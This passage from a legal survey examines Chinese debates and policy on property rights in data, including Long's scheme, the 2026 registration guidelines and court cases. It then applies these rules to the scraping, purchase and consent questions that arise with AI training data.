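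For machine data, Europe has moved away from the kind of right Long proposed, but it has not adopted a pure liability rule. A manufacturer may use non-personal data from the product only under a contract with the user, and a user who can refuse that contract has something like the protection of a property rule. The Act's rules on connected products also do not settle how to treat a review site such as Dianping.

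### The replies

Xiong and He published their defence of property in the next issue of the journal that carried Zhou's article. They do not cite Zhou, but they answer similar doubts from earlier writers, chiefly Mei Xiaying, Ding Xiaodong and Dai Xin. Mei had argued in 2016 that data cannot be the object of a private right, because nobody can control it exclusively and it cannot exist without a physical carrier. Ji had replied that a company can exclude people by technical means, and that indirect control is enough. Ding thought that nobody could clearly define who owns a platform's data. Dai, in a passage that Zhou quotes, wrote that property rights and the free flow of data are very different aims, if not opposing ones.

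Opponents of property usually prefer rules on conduct, such as a ban on unfair copying. Xiong and He answer that these rules already allocate entitlements. In the Dianping case, the court tolerated short extracts but not full reviews, which divided the use of the reviews between the two companies. The court made this division only after the copying had happened, and only for that dispute. Xiong and He think the resulting uncertainty encourages companies to copy first and see what happens, and leads data holders to spend more on blocking copiers or to publish less.

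This shows that the two sides disagree less than they seem to, since both would have the law divide up the uses of data. Xiong and He need a separate argument to show that a general rule made in advance is better than case-by-case rulings. They base it on transaction costs, meaning what people spend on finding out who holds a right, bargaining over it and enforcing it.

Xiong and He would make the right simplest against strangers, who only need to know that they must keep out. Buyers need more detail, such as whether somebody else already has an exclusive licence, and could check a register. Business partners can write their own terms. If partners produce data as a by-product and have agreed nothing, each may use and sell it without asking the others. This directly answers the anticommons problem, because there are several holders and none has a veto. However, one partner can destroy the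 data's market value by giving it away, which Xiong and He accept. They support their claims about costs with examples but no measurements.

Long used the dispute between SF Express and Cainiao to show that companies needed a property right. Xiong and He think Cainiao's claim to the locker data depended mainly on what the two companies' logistics agreement meant, which is awkward for Long's argument.

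Wang, who names Zhou as an opponent, separates the rights of data sources from those of data processors. On Dianping, the platform would own the collection of reviews, diners would keep their rights over personal information, and restaurants could look up and correct their entries. This resembles Long's division between users and companies, with the large difference that Wang gives ordinary users no property in non-personal data. He reasons that they did no extra work to produce it and that nobody could calculate their shares. He agrees that property for every user would obstruct the use of data, so he answers the anticommons objection partly by leaving out the user property right that Long includes.

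Wang answers the charge that property rights would isolate each company's data by arguing that companies without such rights would build stronger technical barriers. Liu similarly warns of an arms race between companies that copy data and companies that block copying, which small firms would lose. But a property right might not reduce these barriers much. Ji points out that owners of software and music still use technical locks even though they have copyright.

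### Long's place in the dispute

Long's articles were widely read. Ji, Liu, and Xiong and He cite both articles, and Zhou criticizes the 2017 scheme, among others. Xiong and He also cite Long as an early supporter of a public register for data. Wang does not cite him, though their schemes are similar.

None of these five works adopts Long's pair of company rights. In 2023 *法学研究* published three articles on data property, including those by Liu and by Xiong and He. Its editors noted that all three favoured property, gave it initially to the data's producer and rejected a bundle of rights. By then Long's claim that data should be property had wide support, but there was much less support for the structure he proposed.

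Long presented his draft in October 2015, which makes him one of the early advocates of property in data, but he did not start the debate. Ji lists several writers who called for such property in 2015 and 2016, and Mei's objection appeared in 2016.

Zhou thought that the Data Twenty Measures, the central policy document of December 2022, should end the theoretical argument, while Wang took it as a basis for property legislation. The argument continued in 2024, when Yu Baihua opposed property in factual data. In 2026 Zhang Anyi argued for an independent enterprise data right, and Ran Gaoran argued for governance in place of exclusive rights.

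## 2022 to 2026: what Chinese law adopted, and what the theory implies for AI training data

In the Data Twenty Measures of December 2022, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, told officials to explore a system of data property rights. The document did not make anyone the owner of data. It is a statement of policy, so a company cannot base a lawsuit on it.

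*Opinions of the CCP Central Committee and the State Council on Constructing* (2023), in CSET's English version, sets out three separate rights in place of ownership: to hold data resources, to process and use data, and to operate data products. Different parties can have these rights. For example, a weather company might hold the readings from its stations, let a university analyse them, and allow a broker to sell forecasts made from them.

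### Three rights where Long had two

One of the three rights now has the same name as one of Long's. In July 2026 the National Data Administration, which is in charge of data policy, issued trial guidelines for registering data rights. It shortened the name of the right to operate data products to 数据经营权, Long's term for his data operation right. But the guidelines define this as the right to provide particular data to others, free or for payment, by transferring or licensing the data, investing it in a company or pledging it as security, whereas Long's right is a standing that a company needs before it may do business with any data at all.

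The official right is closer to the power of benefit inside Long's asset right. The rights to hold and use data correspond roughly to his powers of possession and use. Chinese policy has therefore split something like Long's asset right into three rights and left out his operation right. Even an individual may register all three rights in data she has lawfully collected.

The official rights are also much less exclusive than those Long proposed. Under the guidelines, several holders may have the same right in the same data without excluding each other. Nobody can have a right in data they obtained illegally, but a company cannot use its registration to shut out another lawful holder. An earlier reading of the policy was closer to Long's theory. Zhang Xinbao (2023), in *产权结构性分置下的数据权利配置* ("Allocating data rights under structurally separated property"), read it as creating a third class of property,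 alongside property in things and intellectual property, that holds against everyone.

Users get less than Long wanted. The Data Twenty Measures let them obtain, copy and transfer the data they generate. The guidelines let them register rights in the data they get back if they authorised its collection by contract. A diner could perhaps register her copy of her reviews, but she would have no share in Dianping's collection.

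Both of Long's reasons for giving companies rights appear in the policy, which promises companies a reasonable return on their labour and other investment in order to encourage the supply of data. This is not evidence that he influenced it, because other scholars had made the same arguments by then. An official told Pan (2022), a reporter for the state news agency Xinhua, that the National Development and Reform Commission had led the drafting with experts from several disciplines, but that account is too general to show that Long contributed.

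### Registers, certificates and the 2025 competition law

The agency released the final guidelines on 4 July, according to USITO's *NDA released the Guidelines for Data Property Rights Registration (Trial)*. MLex's *China's trial data-property registry aims to lower costs for data trading* (2026) reports that the registry is meant to reduce repeated compliance checks and make data trading cheaper.

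Registration is voluntary. A registrar checks that the applicant has described the data accurately, obtained it lawfully and shown a clear right to it, then normally publishes the application for five working days so that others can object. The certificate generally lasts up to five years and is renewable. The guidelines set no term for the right itself, which Long suggested should last about fifteen years.

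A company can show the certificate to a buyer, a bank or a court as evidence of its rights. The agency's April draft proposed no new enforcement right, according to China IP Law Update's *China's National Data Administration Issues Draft Guidelines for Data Property Registration (Trial)* (2026). The final version does not add one.

China's intellectual property office has run a separate register since November 2022. It accepts only data that the applicant has processed and that has practical value, so it is closer to Long's asset right. According to Huang, Fan and Song, of Zhejiang University, the 17 provinces and municipalities in the pilot had issued more than 48,000 certificates by the end of 2025.

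Courts have given these certificates some weight. DataTang, a Beijing company, had registered 1,505 hours of recorded speech. A Shanghai company called Yinmu copied about 200 hours of the recordings and displayed them on its website to attract users. The Beijing Internet Court treated the recordings as a trade secret. On appeal, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court held that they were not secret, because DataTang had already published those 200 hours under a licence that allowed only non-commercial use. It still found unfair competition under Article 2, the general clause that had protected Dianping, because Yinmu had broken the licence and used DataTang's resources for its own advantage.

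The court accepted the certificate as preliminary evidence that DataTang had collected the recordings lawfully and had an interest in them. It upheld damages of 100,000 yuan, or 500 yuan for each hour copied. In a dispute between Taobao and a company called Taoshu, a Nanjing court also relied on a certificate as evidence. It awarded the full 30 million yuan claimed for the systematic extraction of business analytics, under trade secret and competition law. In both cases, as Huang and colleagues explain, the certificate helped the plaintiff prove its case but did not give it a new right to sue on.

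In 2025, the legislature revised the Anti-Unfair Competition Law. Since 15 October of that year, the law has specifically barred businesses from using improper means to obtain or use data that another business lawfully holds, if this harms the holder and disrupts competition. Improper means include fraud, coercion, and evading or breaking technical controls. A 2022 draft included an earlier attempt at a clause on commercial data, according to Clifford Chance's *Transforming digital ownership*.

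Data holders no longer depend entirely on the general clause, which partly addresses Long's complaint about uncertainty. But they still have to show that the other company behaved improperly, whereas under Long's asset right they would only have to show that it copied the data without permission.

A statute on enterprise data rights would go further. Wang Yunshan (2026), in *《2026年数字经济发展工作要点》印发* ("Key tasks for the digital economy in 2026 issued"), reported that the data agency planned to advance a digital economy promotion law that year. Zhang Anyi said legislation had been slow because scholars and judges disagreed about what kind of right it should create.

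### What the pilot study measured

Long's case for data property rights depends partly on the claim that protection makes companies invest more. Yang Jing, Chen Zhibin and Feng Sixian (2026) tested a related claim in *数据知识产权保护与企业数据技术创新* ("Data intellectual property protection and firms' data technology innovation"). They compared listed companies in the eight areas that began the data intellectual property pilot in 2022 with companies elsewhere, before and after the pilot started. Their sample had 33,880 yearly observations of companies from 2015 to 2024.

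To measure innovation, they counted patent applications for data technology, such as new methods of storing, analysing or securing data. They used Qwen, a large language model, to classify the patents from their abstracts, after checking its answers against 2,000 abstracts that people had labelled. The two groups of companies had followed similar trends before 2022, but companies in the pilot areas then pulled ahead.

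The study estimated an effect of 0.0759 on the logarithm of one plus the number of patent applications, which means that one plus the number rose by about 8 percent. The study describes the effect as 35.89 percent of the average, but this does not mean that patents rose by 36 percent. Most observations in the sample had no such applications.

The pilot began in the same year that ChatGPT appeared, and several pilot areas are technology centres, so an AI boom could explain some of the difference. The result held when the researchers left out Beijing, Shanghai and China's other two centrally governed cities, which makes that explanation less likely but does not rule it out. The effect was also larger in state-owned companies, which Yang and colleagues suggest is because they respond more readily to government policy and have more resources. If so, companies may have filed some of the extra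 patents to please officials rather than because they felt confident in their property rights.

Even if the pilot caused the whole increase, this is only an indirect test of Long's claim. He expected companies to build and sell more data sets, and a patent on a storage method is not a data set. A secondary result tests the claim more directly. Companies in the pilot areas also reported more data-related intangible assets in their accounts, but that category includes data management systems as well as databases.

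The pilot's certificates also give companies less protection than the right Long proposed. Others can still lawfully collect the same raw data and make their own products from it. If such limited certificates raised investment, China may not need his stronger right.

### Self-driving cars and pooled data

In his 2018 article, Long treats AI as one of several uses of data, along with cloud computing and the internet of things. He compares data property to the roots and trunk of a tree and these uses to its branches. Each use may raise its own problems and need special rules.

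Long's most detailed AI example is the self-driving car. The car's sensors measure its position and speed and detect obstacles. It also needs outside information about traffic, weather and road signs, which a ride-hailing company such as Didi could supply from its drivers' journeys. No carmaker can easily collect all this alone, so he thinks companies should pool their data. He wants the industry to build its own system for sharing, with the state only encouraging it.

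A company might share data more readily if a property right let it sue a partner that misused the data. But the company with the most road data has the least to gain from a pool and could stay out. Long asks regulators to watch for monopoly but gives them no power to make such a company join.

Long did not discuss chatbots or other generative models trained on huge collections of text. The three cases below apply his rules to developers of these models, so the results are inferences.

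### A developer that scrapes a review site

Suppose a start-up copies two million reviews from a public restaurant site and uses them to train a chatbot. It has no contract with the site.

Under Long's rules, the site has an asset right in its collection, and the start-up infringed it by copying, even though anyone could read the pages and the chatbot never shows users a review. Long's principle that a company must not block public access to information would not help the start-up, because diners can still read the site. His compulsory licence would not help either, because it covers only people who bought their data.

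Current Chinese rules are more favorable to the start-up. Under the registration guidelines, it may register rights to hold and use public data that it collected with an automated program, as long as it did not break into a network, disrupt the service, defeat effective technical protections or harm others' lawful interests. It may also register the right to market a product made from the data if the product does not substantially replace the site's own product.

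However, registration would not protect it from a lawsuit. Ye, Zhao and Lu (2026), in *AI 纠纷解决（二）* ("Resolving AI disputes, part two"), warn that large-scale scraping may be unfair competition if it substantially replaces the original service or free-rides on another company's data. A chatbot that recommends restaurants might well replace a review site, but one that only learned informal Chinese from the reviews probably would not. The right Long proposes would treat both chatbots alike, which is simpler for the site but harder to justify, since the second chatbot takes none of its customers.

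The start-up might still lose under copyright law. A long review can be a protected work, and Ye and colleagues think that storing works on a server for training is likely to infringe the right of reproduction. Chuanhong Long, Huiqing Wang and colleagues (2026) add in *Intellectual Property 2026* that China has no clear general exception for text and data mining, and that providers of generative AI services must already use lawfully sourced training data and respect others' intellectual property. But the copyright in a review normally belongs first to the diner who wrote it, so the site could enforce it against the start-up only if diners had transferred or licensed their rights to the site.

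### A developer that buys its data

If a second company bought a set of customer-service conversations to train a commercial model, and the customers were still identifiable, Long's rule on external use would require new consent from each of them. The seller would therefore probably have to anonymise the conversations first.

Once the company has paid a reasonable price, Long's scheme lets it own any valuable new data set it makes from the purchase. A model probably doesn't count as such a data set, because it consists largely of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts to improve the model's answers. Nobody can look up a customer's conversation in them as they could in a table. Long's picture of the tree also suggests that he saw AI as a use of data rather than as data property in itself.

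But his reason for the rule applies well to models. He wanted people who buy data and create new value from it to keep the result, and a trained model can be worth far more than the conversations it was trained on. On either reading, the seller should have no claim to the model unless it can repeat large parts of the original conversations, because selling it would then amount to passing on a copy of the seller's data set.

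The question matters more when a rival copies the model. The developer can use the asset right against the rival if the model is a data set, but must otherwise rely on other law. Zhong Lun's *人工智能3.0* (2025) ("Artificial intelligence 3.0") discusses what it calls China's first case over the unauthorised use of another company's model structure and parameters.

The registration guidelines have a similar test for "derivative data". The developer must have had the right to use the original data, and must have substantially changed its content, form or structure in a way that markedly raises its value. A model would meet a literal reading of this test. However, the application form has fields for details such as the number of records and whether the data is text, images or tables, which suggests that the drafters had ordinary data sets in mind.

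Wei and Pan, in *A Study of Rights Protection Path of Generative Artificial Intelligence Training Data*, argue more broadly that China's property-based framework does not match how developers collect data, train large language models and generate content. The difficulty of classifying a model supports their argument, but the framework still works reasonably well for selling the conversations.

The guidelines also differ from Long on contracts. Registrars first check whether the parties agreed on who would own derivative data, and apply the substantial-change test only if they did not. A powerful seller could therefore demand rights in the buyer's model. Long's rule would help the buyer if it overrode such terms, but he does not say whether it would.

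### When a customer withdraws consent

Under Long's theory, people can withdraw consent at any time. If a customer does so after a model has been trained on her conversation, the developer can delete the conversation from its files but cannot easily remove what the model learned from it. Retraining the whole model for one person would be very expensive.

The traffic table discussed earlier raised a similar problem. An average speed cannot reveal one driver's journey, but a model sometimes repeats a passage from its training data word for word. A sensible version of Long's rule would always require the developer to delete the conversation and leave it out of future training. It would require the developer to correct or withdraw the model only if the model could still reveal information about the customer.

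China's Personal Information Protection Law creates a similar difficulty. Withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful, but the company must delete the information. If deletion is technically hard, the company may only store and secure it. If a model's parameters count as containing the customer's information, one withdrawal could in principle force the company to stop using the whole model. If they do not, she has no remedy against the model even when it repeats her words. Neither result is attractive, so developers have a strong reason to remove personal details before training.

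### A developer that trains for research

A university group wants the same conversations to study how people complain. Long's research rule would entitle the group to paid access, which is more than current law gives it. The group could train a model and publish its findings, but publishing the model would be riskier because others could use it commercially or extract conversations from it.

Chinese law gives the group no such right of access. The Data Twenty Measures encourage free use of some public data for public welfare, but they do not require companies to open their data to researchers. If the group obtains the conversations anyway, it has somewhat more freedom than a business. The 2023 rules on generative AI services do not apply to research models not offered to the public in China. Copyright law also lets researchers copy published works, but only in small quantities, which is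 little help in training a large model.

The DataTang judgment is relevant if the group later starts a company. Yinmu displayed the recordings but did not train a model on them, so the court did not decide how a non-commercial licence applies to training. But its reasoning suggests that making data public for non-commercial use does not permit businesses to use it commercially. A start-up that took over the university's model might need a new licence from the company that supplied the conversations.

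### Who would gain from a right in training data

Long's right would help companies like DataTang, and the incentive argument for it is strong in such cases. Building a large speech collection takes planned work, and a rival can copy the finished files almost for free. Protecting the collection would not stop anyone else from studying human speech, because they could make their own recordings.

The incentive argument for data property rights is weaker for data that a business produces anyway. A restaurant site collects reviews to attract diners, and would probably do so even if AI developers paid it nothing. Charging developers for the reviews would move money to the site but might not give the public more data.

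The evidence on supply is mixed. Huang and colleagues report that China had more than 110,000 high-quality data sets in 2025, 61.1 percent more than a year earlier, without an exclusive right like the one Long proposes. But Lin Tao (2025), in *我国AI训练数据生产流通的制约因素与应对策略研究* ("Constraints on the production and circulation of AI training data in China"), considers the country's training data insufficient, poor in quality and scattered. Among other remedies, Lin proposes open data sets from research institutions and exemptions from intellectual property law, which would make data easier to use but give its holders less control. Shi Jianzhong (2025), in *数据分层确权的法理构造* ("The legal theory of layered data rights"), instead blames unclear property rights for companies' weak incentives to supply data.

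Registration certificates have not yet created much of a market for data. In a 2025 survey of 1,049 holders of data intellectual property certificates in Zhejiang, 171 had put their registered data to commercial use. Of those 171, about three-quarters had used it to develop their own products or services, 15 percent reported licensing it, and 14 percent reported a combined transfer and licence. Most holders seem to value data mainly for their own use, though Long could fairly reply that these certificates are weaker than his asset right.

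This would make his right especially valuable to large platforms. A platform can train a model on its own users' data, as long as it stays within the purposes it described to them. A start-up would have to buy the same data, and the platform could refuse to sell. Even a willing platform would need fresh consent from every identifiable user. Long's privacy rules, which he meant to limit companies, would therefore also protect the platform from competition. The start-up might also face a version of the anticommons problem if it needed licences from dozens of other holders, any of which could hold out for a high price.

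A liability rule would remove these vetoes. *生成式人工智能训练数据利用作品的法定许可* (2025) ("A statutory licence for using works to train generative AI") proposes one for copyright, under which developers could train on protected works without asking but would have to pay a set fee. It aims partly to stop a company that controls many works from shutting out rival developers. Applying such a licence to Long's asset right would get DataTang paid for its recordings and stop a review platform from refusing every competitor. Somebody would still have to set the fee, and one too low to cover the cost of recording would discourage new speech collections. The licence also could not replace customers' consent, so it would work best for data that contains no personal information.
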